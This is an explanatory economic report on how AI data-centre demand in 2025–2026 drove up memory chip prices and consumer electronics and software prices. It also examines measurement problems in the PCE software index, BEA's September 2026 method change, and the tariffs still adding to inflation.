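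That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings the total for 2026 to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Some of this spending is not for AI, and some of it is outside the United States. Amazon, for example, puts only "the majority" of its spending into its cloud computing business. But a large share goes on electronics. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on the data centres themselves.

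Higher chip prices also explain some of the increase in spending. Microsoft said in April that they accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion it was then planning to spend that year, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports. The amount of equipment bought has therefore grown less than spending. Microsoft's estimate also suggests that the hyperscalers respond to higher chip prices mostly by raising their budgets, which makes it hard for a laptop maker to outbid them.

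### Why are memory chips scarce?

A computer needs two kinds of memory chip. DRAM, often called RAM, holds whatever the processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Flash memory, mainly NAND, keeps files without power and has largely replaced hard disks in laptops. AI servers need large amounts of both.

A few companies, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. They can use much of their factory capacity to make either server memory or laptop and phone memory, and have good reason to favour whichever earns more.

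The shortage spread beyond the specialised memory that sits beside AI processors because running AI models for millions of users also takes ordinary servers. *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, describes how cloud companies extended their orders to general-purpose servers and the more ordinary DRAM they use. Buyers of every kind then struggled to get enough DRAM.

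Chipmakers were still moving capacity to servers in the last quarter of 2026, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research. Phone makers were short of memory even though they were making fewer phones. PC makers kept buying heavily because they expected supplies to be tight in 2027. Buying ahead is sensible for each PC maker, but it makes the present shortage worse.

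Supply has barely grown in response. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher. Revenue was therefore 4.69 times as large on 1.04 times the volume, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. (Part of that may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of DRAM.)

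New factories would help lower memory prices, but a memory plant takes more than two years to build and ramp up, according to BeInCrypto's *Chipflation Is the Inflation Driver Markets Are Missing, Binance Research Warns*. A company that decided to build one when prices rose sharply in late 2025 would get little output from it before 2028.

### How far have memory prices risen?

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with chipmakers, usually every quarter. The table shows estimates of how much these prices rose from one quarter to the next. Most are TrendForce forecasts, taken from SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025), TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026), TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in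 Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from the bank Citi, as reported by the website Live in the Future.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | – |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | +44% | +53% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% |

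Multiplying the first four DRAM figures together gives a price in the third quarter of 2026 that is 4.5 to 5 times as high as a year earlier. Counterpoint's revenue and shipment figures imply a similar increase, so the forecasts are probably close to correct.

Memory prices rose more than specialists had expected. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the firm's forecast for that quarter's increase in DRAM prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. A month later, the forecast was 45–50 percent. Device makers that had set their 2026 prices in the autumn of 2025 would have badly underestimated their costs.

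US government data show the same pressure to a lesser degree. The prices that manufacturers received for computer storage devices rose a record 32 percent in the year to June 2026, according to the brokerage firm Charles Schwab.

By late 2026 DRAM prices were rising much more slowly, but the shortage had not ended. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50 percent over the next two or three quarters. TrendForce's milder forecast, from 18 November, has DRAM prices rising by 5–10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8 percent in the second, and 0–5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices at the end of 2027 would then be 8–31 percent higher than a year earlier.

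The two accounts can be reconciled. According to TrendForce, PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford by the summer, so chipmakers can't raise prices as fast as before, however little they have to sell. A shortage may then lead to missing products more than to higher prices. Inflation measures how fast prices rise, so the slowdown matters even if neither TrendForce nor Counterpoint expects prices to return to their old levels in 2027.

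### From the chip to the shop

The effect of higher memory prices on a product's retail price depends on memory's share of the product's cost and on pass-through, the share of a cost increase that sellers hand on to buyers. For example, suppose a laptop sells for $1,000 and costs its maker $800, of which 10 percent, or $80, is memory. If the price of memory doubles, the laptop costs $80 more to make.

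| Invented laptop | Before | After, half pass-through | After, full pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Other costs | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| Seller's margin | $200 | $160 | $200 |
| Retail price | $1,000 | $1,040 | $1,080 |

The shop price rises by 8 percent if the maker passes on all of the extra cost, and by 4 percent if it passes on half and loses $40 of margin on each laptop. But memory prices far more than doubled. If memory cost four times as much, the extra cost would be $240, and the laptop's price would rise by 24 percent if the maker passed on all of it or 12 percent if it passed on half.

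Apple's price rises were about this size. On 25 June 2026 it raised MacBook and iPad prices by $100 to $300, and Microsoft announced increases of $100 and $150 for its Xbox consoles, which took effect on 1 August. *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes* (Ortutay, 2026) gives Apple's old and new prices. *Xbox Consoles Are Getting Another Price Increase In August* (Stewart, 2026) lists new Xbox prices calculated from Microsoft's announcement.

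| Product | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo, entry-level | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18% |
| iPad Air, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25% |
| iPad Pro, 256 GB | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $400 | $500 | 25% |
| Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $650 | $800 | 23% |

Apple directly blamed data centres for its price increases. "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly," the company said. Companies have an incentive to blame others when they raise prices, but there is other evidence in this case. Apple usually raises prices when it releases a new model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but this time it didn't wait for one. Fortune (2026) reports that the $1,999 MacBook Pro was the same machine that had cost $300 less a few days earlier,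 so buyers were not paying for a better product. Axios' *The AI price shock is here* (2026) reports that Sony and Nintendo had also recently raised their console prices.

Import prices for computers and their parts had risen by 37 percent since the end of 2024, according to JPMorgan figures in Webull's *AI Memory Boom Is Causing ‘Chipflation’*. The official import price index leaves out tariffs, so most of that increase must have come from foreign suppliers charging more. Tariffs could in principle also explain some of the rise in device prices, since most of these devices are imported.

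Microsoft is affected by the shortage and is also one of the four companies whose data-centre orders helped cause it. Xbox (2026) announced that console memory and storage prices had risen more than 2.5 times, and that it expected them to double again by the autumn of 2027. It also said that it typically sells consoles for less than they cost to make. Microsoft therefore had less room than Apple to absorb the increase, because it had no profit on the console to give up.

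Apple said it had shielded customers from higher memory costs for a while, although contract prices had been climbing steeply since late 2025. Inventories also delay price rises, because a laptop on sale today contains memory that its maker bought months ago. 蘇 reports that laptop makers would not start using their more expensive memory until the last quarter of 2026.

This lag may help to explain the September minutes. Memory prices rose fastest in early 2026, and their growth had slowed sharply by September. But shop prices were still catching up, so an official watching consumer goods could reasonably see a growing AI effect.

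Pass-through can also exceed 100 percent. A maker that always charges 25 percent more than its costs would raise the price of the invented laptop by $100 when its costs rose by $80. Live in the Future claims that Apple charged customers about three dollars more for each extra dollar it paid for memory. Outsiders can't confirm that because Apple doesn't publish what it pays for components. Its costs will also have kept rising after June. Other makers may keep the price down by putting less memory in the device.

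Even large price increases on these products have little effect on the overall index, because households spend only a small part of their budgets on them. JPMorgan's Abiel Reinhart estimated that the memory shock could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to inflation. The research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance put the direct effect on the CPI at only about 0.1 point. Reinhart's higher figure would account for just under a third of the gap between October's core PCE inflation of 3.3 percent and 2 percent. The effect on core goods inflation alone would be several times larger, because core goods make up less than a quarter of the core index.

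### How do computing costs reach software prices?

A software company can sell another copy of a program without buying more memory chips. For decades this made software cheap to supply, and consumer prices for it fell for much of the past decade. But in June 2026 the CPI for software was 17 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest annual increase on record, according to Charles Schwab.

AI could be raising software prices by making chips scarce. Many programs now store files and do some of their work on remote servers. The software company either owns those servers or rents them, often from a hyperscaler, and pays more in both cases when chips are scarce. Morgan Stanley analysts saw memory prices pushing up cloud costs as well as producer prices, according to techpartner.news' *AI 'chipflation' spreading from data centers to wider economy, Morgan Stanley warns*.

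AI features also raise the cost of serving each customer. Once a company has written a word processor, another user costs it almost nothing, but an AI assistant inside the word processor uses computing time for every request. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $10 a month and the company spends $1 of that on computing. If an assistant raises the computing bill to $3 and the company passes on the full increase, the subscription rises 20 percent, to $12. If the company sells only one version, customers who never use the assistant may also have to pay the extra $2.

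Several economists favour this kind of explanation. GSFM's *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation*, a fund manager's note, attributes the price increases to an extreme mismatch between the supply of computing capacity and the demand for it. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, groups software, computers and other electronics together and says their price increases "likely" reflect data centres' demand for chips and other components.

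The case for software is nonetheless weaker than for laptops, because it rests largely on timing. Apple and Microsoft named memory as their reason for raising prices, and anyone can compare their prices with the price of chips. A software company might also charge more for a subscription when its costs have not risen, because customers find it hard to leave or are willing to pay for new features. If the features are worth the money, part of the higher price pays for a better product, which a price index should not count as inflation.

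AI could even hold some software prices down. Axios reports that economists at Goldman Sachs suggested businesses facing large new bills for AI may cut back on other software. That would make it harder for software companies to raise prices, at least for products they also sell to businesses.

The investment firm PIMCO thinks computing costs could also be raising the prices of streaming and mobile phone services. Because these are services, the increases would raise core inflation but not core goods inflation.

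### Why isn't electricity part of core goods?

Data centres use a lot of power. In the Federal Reserve's minutes for June, many officials named electricity alongside technology products when they discussed AI and prices. Fed governor Lisa Cook said in a May speech that electricity and water prices had each risen by about 5 percent over the previous year.

Electricity is outside core goods for two reasons. Core inflation leaves out energy, which includes household electricity. Statisticians also classify electricity as a utility service rather than a good, so it would not be in core goods even if core inflation included energy. Water is also a utility service, but it is not energy, so it belongs to core services.

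When a data centre raises household electricity bills nearby, the increase counts in total inflation. But core goods exclude energy, so those bills can't be what officials meant in September when they said that AI was affecting core goods prices. Electricity could affect those prices only indirectly, if factories and shops paid more for power and charged more for their products.

### Is a dearer laptop really inflation?

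Inflation is a general rise in prices, whereas a memory shortage makes laptops and consoles more expensive compared with other things, which economists call a change in relative prices. If a household pays $200 more for a laptop and its income stays the same, it has $200 less for everything else. GSFM argues in its note that people whose incomes don't keep up with technology prices may have to choose between gadgets and dining out. Restaurants with fewer customers would find it harder to raise their prices, so the average of all prices might hardly change.

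Even if no other prices fall to offset it, a one-time price increase raises 12-month inflation for only a year. Suppose that devices make up 2 percent of household spending and their prices rise once by 20 percent (both figures are invented). The price index rises by 0.4 percent, and 12-month inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher than it would have been. A year later, both months in the comparison include the higher prices, so the effect on inflation is gone, though the devices still cost 20 percent more than they did before the increase.

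So the increases matter for lasting inflation only if they spread to other prices or continue. The evidence on whether they are spreading is mixed. PIMCO (2026) compared core PCE inflation, about 3.4 percent in May, with several measures that are less sensitive to a few extreme prices. These include median inflation, which takes the middle price change when all are ranked by size, and the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest changes before averaging the rest. The measures were mostly between 2.5 and 3 percent, and PIMCO traced much of the gap to software and investment management fees. We would expect this pattern if a few unusual categories were pulling up the average.

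Workers who have to pay more for laptops, electricity and petrol might demand higher wages, and employers would then raise other prices to cover them. This was not yet happening in August 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, average hourly earnings rose by only 3.1 percent over the 12 months to August, which was less than total inflation and a slower rate than a year earlier.

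However, 2.5 to 3 percent is still above the Fed's goal, so the rest of the basket isn't offsetting more expensive technology. Warsh said in his September opening statement that prices in too many categories were still rising by more than 3 percent, according to the Federal Reserve transcript. Tariffs and oil could explain some of those increases, so they don't prove that AI's effect has spread, but they make it harder to treat software and laptops as exceptions.

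Cook worried in May that, after repeated temporary shocks, firms may start to build such shocks into their pricing and workers into their wage negotiations. She argued that demand from AI could be "yet another shock". The wage figures suggest that workers had not done so by August. Firms may have begun to, if Waller was right in November that they had become more willing to pass on their costs.

Prices are also more likely to keep rising than in the textbook case of a single jump. Amazon and Google both expect to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, and new memory plants won't add much supply before then. How long technology prices will add to inflation depends largely on which forecast of memory prices is right. TrendForce's figures imply that DRAM prices will rise by about 35 to 70 percent between the second quarter of 2026 and the autumn of 2027, mostly early in that period. Device prices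 would then rise more slowly during 2027, even if a MacBook never returned to its old price. Microsoft was expecting memory and storage prices to double over roughly the same period, which would probably lead to another round of price rises like June's.

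## How much of the measured rise is real, and how much is a flaw in the index?

Software prices in the PCE index rose extraordinarily fast in early 2026, and some of that rise was probably an error. Flash drives affected the index although they don't belong in BEA's software category, and the index wasn't adjusted for improvements to the software. But software producers were also charging much more, and core goods prices were rising unusually fast even without software. BEA changed its method on 30 September 2026, which lowered measured inflation somewhat, but AI was still a cause.

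### How did such a small category matter so much?

Prices in the category "computer software and accessories" rose by about 20 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. Barbarino and colleagues give this as an annualised rate of 73 percent, the result of three such rises in a row. The four-month rise is remarkable for a category whose prices had fallen by about 5 percent a year since 2000. The previous four-month record, from April 2025, was a little more than a third as fast.

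Multiplying software's 5.1 percent weight in the core goods basket by the price increase suggests that it added 3.7 percentage points to core goods inflation, but this is too high. BEA's formula for the PCE index keeps updating the weights as households change what they buy, and under such a formula a very large price increase counts for less than simple multiplication implies. Barbarino and colleagues therefore use a standard approximation:

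contribution ≈ average weight × ln(new price ÷ old price)

The natural logarithm, ln, is almost the same as the percentage change when a price moves a little, and much smaller when a price jumps. For software the calculation is:

0.051 × ln(1.7314) = 0.051 × 0.549 = 0.028

By the formula, software added 2.8 percentage points to the annualised core goods rate. The paper's comparison of the index with and without software gives the same answer. In the whole core basket, where software has a weight of 1.2 percent, the formula gives about 0.66 points.

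In a similar outside estimate, GSFM calculated that software accounted for 60 percent of core goods inflation over the six months to April 2026, and that goods accounted for almost all of the increase in core inflation over that period.

Over the 12 months to March, as Barbarino and colleagues point out, software added only half a point to core goods inflation and 0.1 points to core inflation, because for much of that time it was still getting cheaper. Even so, these contributions were about four standard deviations from their historical averages. (A standard deviation measures how far a number typically strays from its average, so four is very unusual. The four-month contributions were more than nine away.)

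The 12-month contribution should have grown after March, as the months of falling prices dropped out of the comparison. By October 2026 the 12-month window contained the whole surge. If software prices had stayed at their March level, they would have been about 20 percent higher in October than a year earlier. By the same formula, they would have added about 0.9 points to core goods inflation and 0.2 points to core inflation. These figures assume BEA's old method, and they are a better guide than the 2.8 points to what officials saw in the autumn.

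### Why were flash drives in the software index?

BEA used the CPI for "computer software and accessories" as the price index for its own category of the same name, but the two categories contain different products. In the CPI, "accessories" means storage media such as flash drives and blank DVDs, while keyboards and webcams are classified elsewhere. BEA's category has no storage media. It consists of software publishers' products (84 percent) and services such as web hosting (16 percent).

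This matters because the memory shortage made flash drives much more expensive, so their prices are a poor guide to software prices. Barbarino and colleagues checked several online shops and found that the 20 best-selling flash drives cost about 69 percent more than in November. Prices of blank CDs and DVDs had hardly changed, and blank Blu-ray discs cost 10 percent more. They gave the four products equal weight and got an average rise of 19.5 percent over four months, or 70.6 percent annualised.

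They then needed to know how much storage media count for in the CPI category, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish. They made two estimates:

- In the bureau's 2024 spending survey, portable memory was about 11 percent of what households spent on the category. At that weight, storage media supplied 7.8 of the 73 percentage points.
- A statistical model, which looked for the mix of software and storage producer prices that best matched the CPI category, gave storage media a weight of 30 percent. They then supplied 21.1 points.

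The paper's main calculations use the 30 percent figure, although the evidence for it is thin. The model compares separate four-month periods between January 2024 and April 2026, so it has only about seven observations. Over the full sample, which begins in the late 1990s, the model explains just 1 percent of the variation in the index. The authors say they do "not take it too literally".

Flash drive prices did rise, largely because of the AI boom. Removing them from the software category corrects where they were counted and how much weight they were given. Households spend very little on flash drives, but BEA used their prices to help measure prices for a category that makes up more than 1 percent of core spending.

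### How much do households spend on software?

The two agencies weight software and accessories very differently, at 0.035 percent of the core CPI and 1.2 percent of the core PCE index. With the CPI weight, the same four-month surge would have added about 0.02 percentage points to core inflation instead of 0.66.

The spending figures behind these weights also differ widely. In the household survey used for the CPI, the average household reported spending about $35 on software, apps and portable memory in 2024. In BEA's accounts, household spending on the PCE category was $94.7 billion in 2017, or more than $700 per household.

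Manuel Abecasis, an economist at Goldman Sachs, suspects that BEA gives software too much weight. Barbarino and colleagues cite his explanation that the Economic Census asks businesses how much software they sell to individuals, some of whom buy it mainly for work. The survey used for the CPI tells households to leave out such purchases. BEA's category may also include online gaming services that the CPI counts separately.

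Barbarino and colleagues reply that nobody knows how large this problem is, and that survey respondents forget some of their purchases. A monthly subscription that renews automatically is presumably easy to forget. The true figure may well lie between the two. The contribution to inflation is proportional to the weight, so if BEA's weight were twice as high as it should be, software's 2.8 points would really be about 1.4.

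### Why are subscriptions hard to measure?

Price statisticians follow the price of the same product from month to month and switch to a substitute only when the original is no longer on sale. Economists call this the matched-model method.

The index worked reasonably well when people bought software in boxes. When a new version came out, shops cut the price of the old one, and the discount roughly reflected how much better the new version was. The index therefore made some allowance for quality without anyone having to estimate it, which is one reason measured software prices fell for so long.

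Subscription software has no old version to sell at a discount. The company updates the program every few weeks and charges the same monthly fee until it raises the price. The whole increase then counts as inflation in the index, even if the program is much better than it was a year earlier. For some other products, statisticians estimate what each feature is worth and subtract the value of improvements, a technique called hedonic adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't do this for software.

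AI assistants complicate the measurement because customers can use more of the service without paying more. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and asks the assistant 100 questions, and a year later pays $12 and asks 200. The fee has risen by 20 percent, but the price per question has fallen from 10 cents to 6. Barbarino and colleagues argue that an index that tracks only the fee counts some of this extra use as a price increase.

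However, software companies were selling subscriptions and updating them continuously long before November 2025. If the index had missed the same amount of improvement every year, its inflation rate would always have been too high but would not have suddenly jumped. Missed improvements can explain the surge only if software began improving much faster in late 2025, or if many companies charged for several years of improvements at once. Both are possible, since companies were adding AI features to their products, but the authors have no direct evidence of either.

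### What do the Fed authors' corrections show?

Barbarino, Diercks and Miran calculated what inflation would have been under several assumptions. All the figures are annualised rates for the four months to March 2026.

| Assumption | Software prices | Software's contribution to core goods inflation | Core goods inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | +73.1% | 2.80 points | 5.5% |
| Storage media removed | +52.0% | 2.14 points | 4.8% |
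| Storage media removed, and a quarter of AI benchmark gains counted as better quality | +22.0% | 1.01 points | 3.7% |
| Storage media removed, and half of AI benchmark gains counted as better quality | +1.1% | 0.06 points | 2.7% |
| Software prices follow their long-term trend | −5.3% | −0.28 points | 2.4% |

The last row shows the most extreme case, in which the entire surge is an error and software was getting cheaper at its usual pace. Core goods inflation would still have been 2.4 percent, far above its long-run average, so mismeasured software prices cannot explain the whole rise in goods prices.

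The step from 2.80 to 2.14 points is flawed because the authors remove storage media by subtracting the 21.1 points these products contributed, but leave their 30 percent weight in the category. That amounts to assuming that prices didn't change for nearly a third of BEA's software category. If storage media don't belong there, the remaining products should take over their weight. By the authors' figures, prices for software and apps alone rose 74.3 percent, slightly more than for the category as a whole, so removing storage media would leave the contribution almost unchanged at 2.8 points.

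Correcting for the contents of the category could still be worthwhile, for two reasons the table leaves out. First, web hosting and similar services make up 16 percent of BEA's category, and the paper reports that producer prices for these services have risen by only 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic. If that pace continued in early 2026, software's contribution would be about 2.5 points. Second, flash drives probably dominate the storage media that the CPI tracks, since few people now buy blank CDs. If so, flash drives explain more of the surge and software less. Assigning the survey's entire 11 percent weight to flash drives lowers software's contribution to about 1.7 points. The paper's estimate of 2.14 points lies between these two results, so it may be about right even though the calculation behind it is wrong.

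### Do better AI benchmarks mean better consumer software?

The largest reductions in the table come from the quality adjustment, for which the evidence is weakest. The authors had no direct measure of how much consumer software had improved. They used AI benchmarks instead, which are standard tests of how many problems an AI model can solve in areas such as coding, mathematics and law. They compared three pairs of successive models over roughly the period of the price surge:

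| Models compared | Average improvement in benchmark results |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | 56.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 38.3% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 25.3% |

The average over all 117 comparisons was 39.4 percent. Barbarino and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably an upper bound on the improvement in consumer software, so they count only a quarter or half of it.

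A quarter may sound cautious, but it means that consumer software became almost 10 percent better in four months. That is an annualised improvement of about 33 percent, and the authors deduct it from the price rise:

1.743 ÷ 1.326 = 1.314

The adjustment reduces the rise in software and app prices from 74 percent to 31 percent. The paper's table shows 22 percent because the paper again assumes no price change for 30 percent of the category. Without that assumption, software's contribution would be 1.4 points instead of 1.0. Counting half the benchmark gains means that software improved by almost 20 percent in four months, which removes nearly the whole price rise. Counting all of them would mean that quality-adjusted software prices were falling at an annualised rate of about 36 percent, several times faster than their average rate during the long decline. This suggests that benchmarks greatly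 exaggerate the benefit to consumers.

The category includes video games and phone apps, many of which don't use the latest AI models, and some people with an AI assistant in their word processor never open it. Percentage gains in test scores are also a poor measure of value. A model that goes from solving 10 percent of problems to 20 percent has improved by 100 percent, while one that goes from 80 to 90 percent has improved by only 12.5 percent, but people may find only the second model reliable enough to pay for.

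The choice of models also matters a great deal. Counting a quarter of the gains would have lowered software's contribution to about 1.4 points with only the Gemini comparison, and to about 0.6 with only the GPT comparison. A method for measuring consumer software prices should not depend so heavily on which company's AI model the researcher chooses.

Producer prices are probably a better check on whether the surge was real. In the Federal Reserve's data for the note's charts, producer prices for application software rose at an annualised rate of about 30 percent over the four months, the fastest in a series that goes back to 2015. That index excludes flash drives. At that rate, software would have added about 1.3 points to core goods inflation, slightly less than half of the published contribution. The check is imperfect because the index includes software that companies sell to other businesses,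 and it may also miss improvements in quality.

Seasonal pricing may also have contributed. Barbarino and colleagues note that growth in several producer prices for software appeared to slow going into April, much as it had in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rise may happen every winter. But a standard seasonal adjustment to the CPI category made little difference, and that index kept rising at about the same pace in April.

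The paper concludes that measurement error may account for between a quarter and well over half of software's contribution. The producer prices fit the middle of that range fairly well. The upper end needs much better evidence because it depends on benchmark gains that consumers may hardly have noticed.

### What did BEA change on 30 September?

BEA revises its accounts every autumn, and the 2026 revision included new methods for three consumer prices (BEA, *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2026). Of the three, only software is a core good.

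For software, BEA now combines the CPI category, which it previously used alone, with producer prices for game publishing and for web hosting and related services. This brings the index closer to what BEA's category contains. However, flash drives still have some influence through the CPI series, and BEA did not announce any adjustment for better quality. The change therefore only partly addresses one of the problems that Barbarino and colleagues raised, and does not address the rest.

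The effect depends on how fast the added prices rise and how much weight they get. Suppose the CPI series keeps half the weight and the other two rise by 2 percent a year (both assumptions are invented). A 73 percent surge would then shrink to about 38 percent, and software's contribution to core goods inflation would fall from 2.8 to about 1.6 points. But hosting companies need the same scarce computing equipment as AI developers, and if hosting prices rise sharply, the new index will show more inflation from AI than in this example.

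BEA had been measuring legal services prices with a CPI series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) last published for September 2024. BLS kept supplying the numbers privately, although they did not meet its publication standards, and BEA found that they had begun to swing in ways that no other data confirmed. BEA replaced them with producer prices for the kinds of legal work that households buy.

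BEA also changed how it measures portfolio management, the business of investing other people's money for a fee. Managers commonly charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so their fees rise with the stock market even if they do no extra work. BEA used to divide total spending on these services by a producer price index to find the quantity. It now estimates the quantity from employment data for the industry and divides spending by that quantity to find the price. If spending rises by 10 percent and the estimated quantity by 2 percent, for example, the price rises by about 8 percent. A stock market boom can therefore still raise measured inflation, though perhaps at a different time or by a different amount than under the old method.

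AI can also raise core inflation through share prices. According to the Federal Reserve's September minutes, companies benefiting directly from AI investment had been outperforming the rest of the stock market. Higher share prices raise investment management fees, which count as services. An official who attributed some core inflation to AI could have had these fees in mind, but they can't explain a rise in goods prices.

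### Did inflation fall after the revision?

August inflation was even lower than the Fed's staff had expected under the new methods, but it rose again over the next two months. The September and October figures come from BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

| 12-month PCE inflation, 2026 | Total | Core |
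|---|---|---|
| August, staff estimate, old method | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| August, staff estimate, new method | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| August, published | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| September, published | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| October, published | 3.8% | 3.3% |

The published August rates were 0.4 points below the staff's estimates on the old method. The staff had expected the new methods to lower inflation by only half that much. The rest of the gap could have come from other parts of the annual revision, which brought in new tax records and business surveys. Or prices in August may have risen less than the staff had estimated from the consumer and producer price indexes.

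The increase from August to October is easier to interpret because all three published figures use the new methods. Core inflation rose by 0.3 points in two months to a three-year high, only 0.1 points below the staff's August estimate on the old method. By November, it was clear that better statistics had not solved the Fed's problem.

The monthly figures also show a pickup. Core prices rose by 0.1 percent in June and 0.2 percent in July, according to BEA (2026), and then by 0.3 percent in both September and October, equivalent to about 3.7 percent a year. The summer figures use the old method, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change in method could explain the difference only if the new method gives higher monthly rates.

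These releases don't show whether AI was responsible, because they have no separate figures for software or core goods, which BEA puts in its more detailed tables. But officials still included AI in their explanations after the revision, as ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) shows in its account of the October meeting.

### Was the change politically convenient?

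BEA belongs to the Commerce Department, so the president's administration oversees the agency that measures inflation. In July the Korean newspaper Herald Economy asked in a headline whether the department was giving the Fed "supporting fire" in its war on inflation (*연준 ‘인플레와의 전쟁’에 상무부 ‘지원사격’?*, 2026). The article reported that the new method would lower PCE inflation by 0.2 points. Sherman wrote in August, in *The Fed's Preferred Inflation Gauge Is About To Change* (2026), that lower core readings could change the debate over whether the Fed should hold interest rates steady.

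Stephen Miran, who co-wrote the Fed note, also had a stake in that debate. As a Fed governor, he voted in late 2025 for larger rate cuts than his colleagues wanted, and a finding that inflation is overstated supports lower rates. His stake is a reason to check the note's calculations carefully, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. The note explains its steps, so anyone can check them.

The evidence against political interference is fairly strong. BEA described the changes in June, three months before they took effect, and gave a technical reason for each. In August, BEA (2026) explained again that it updates its methods every autumn and typically revises the past five years of data. The legal services change would have been hard to avoid, because BEA was using numbers too unreliable to publish.

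Fisher Investments reassures readers that no single measure will decide what Fed officials do, because they have "a big dashboard" and will go on arguing about everything on it. The September meeting supports this, since officials raised rates even though they knew the new method would probably put core inflation at about 3.2 percent.

A less obvious bias could arise without political pressure. Economists look for mistakes where prices behave strangely, and in early 2026 the strangest prices were pushing inflation up. A faulty index that made inflation look too low might have attracted much less attention. If statisticians mostly find and correct errors that overstate inflation, measured inflation will tend to be too low even when every correction is right. The new software index may provide a test, since BEA should keep using it even if rising hosting prices begin to push it up.

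### How much of AI's effect remains?

Based on the figures above, software probably added about 0.2 points to core inflation in the 12 months to October under the old method. The new method will have removed some of this, but probably not all, because the new index still includes the CPI series. So software's remaining contribution is likely between zero and 0.2 points.

The revision did not change the method for laptops, phones or game consoles. Estimates of the memory shortage's effect on inflation range from Binance's 0.1 points to 0.4, the top of JPMorgan's range. Adding software's effect gives a total of 0.1 to 0.6 points, out of the 1.3 points by which core inflation exceeded 2 percent in October. The total is approximate because Binance's figure is for the CPI, JPMorgan's is for what the shortage could add rather than what it had added, and some of the effect on software may be counted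 twice. The total also leaves out investment fees and any effect of AI spending on wages and total demand.

Fed economists cited by the Minneapolis Fed estimate that tariffs were adding 0.8 points to core PCE inflation in February, which is more than even a 0.6-point effect from AI. The tariff effect has probably shrunk since then, so the two could have been closer by the autumn. AI's effect is concentrated in core goods, so officials could reasonably notice it there first.

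The software part of the effect should start to fade from the 12-month rates when BEA publishes the November figures on 23 December, because the surge that began in November 2025 will gradually drop out of the comparison. By March 2027 the effect will be gone, unless software prices have kept rising.

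## How much do tariffs still add, and why would their effect fade?

Tariffs were still adding to inflation in the summer of 2026, but probably less than at the start of the year. Fed economists put the tariffs' contribution to core PCE inflation at about 0.8 percentage points in February and March, and at 0.2 to 0.4 points in July. Shoppers were still paying the higher prices, but the oldest increases were dropping out of the 12-month rate. New tariffs and sellers who are slow to raise prices can delay the decline in the tariffs' effect, and the Iran war has separately raised the cost of goods.

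### Which tariffs were in force in autumn 2026?

President Donald Trump imposed the broadest tariffs of 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Four days later the administration replaced them with a 10 percent surcharge on most imports, under a different law that limits such surcharges to 150 days. When the surcharge expired on 24 July, the administration imposed new duties on goods from about 60 trading partners, which it accuses of failing to ban products made with forced labour.

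The table shows the main tariffs in force by the autumn, according to York and Durante at the Tax Foundation, a think tank. Rates are lower for some countries with trade deals.

| Imports | Tariff | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, aluminium and copper | 50% | March 2025 |
| Cars | 25% | April 2025 |
| Car parts | 25% | May 2025 |
| Heavy trucks | 25% | November 2025 |
| Furniture; lumber | 25%; 10% | October 2025 |
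| Brazilian goods | 25% | 22 July 2026 |
| Goods under the forced-labour duties | 10% or 12.5% | 24 July 2026 |
| Patented medicines | 100% | 31 July 2026 |
| Some Canadian goods | 50% | 22 August 2026 |
| Drones | 25% or 100% | Mostly 2 September 2026 |

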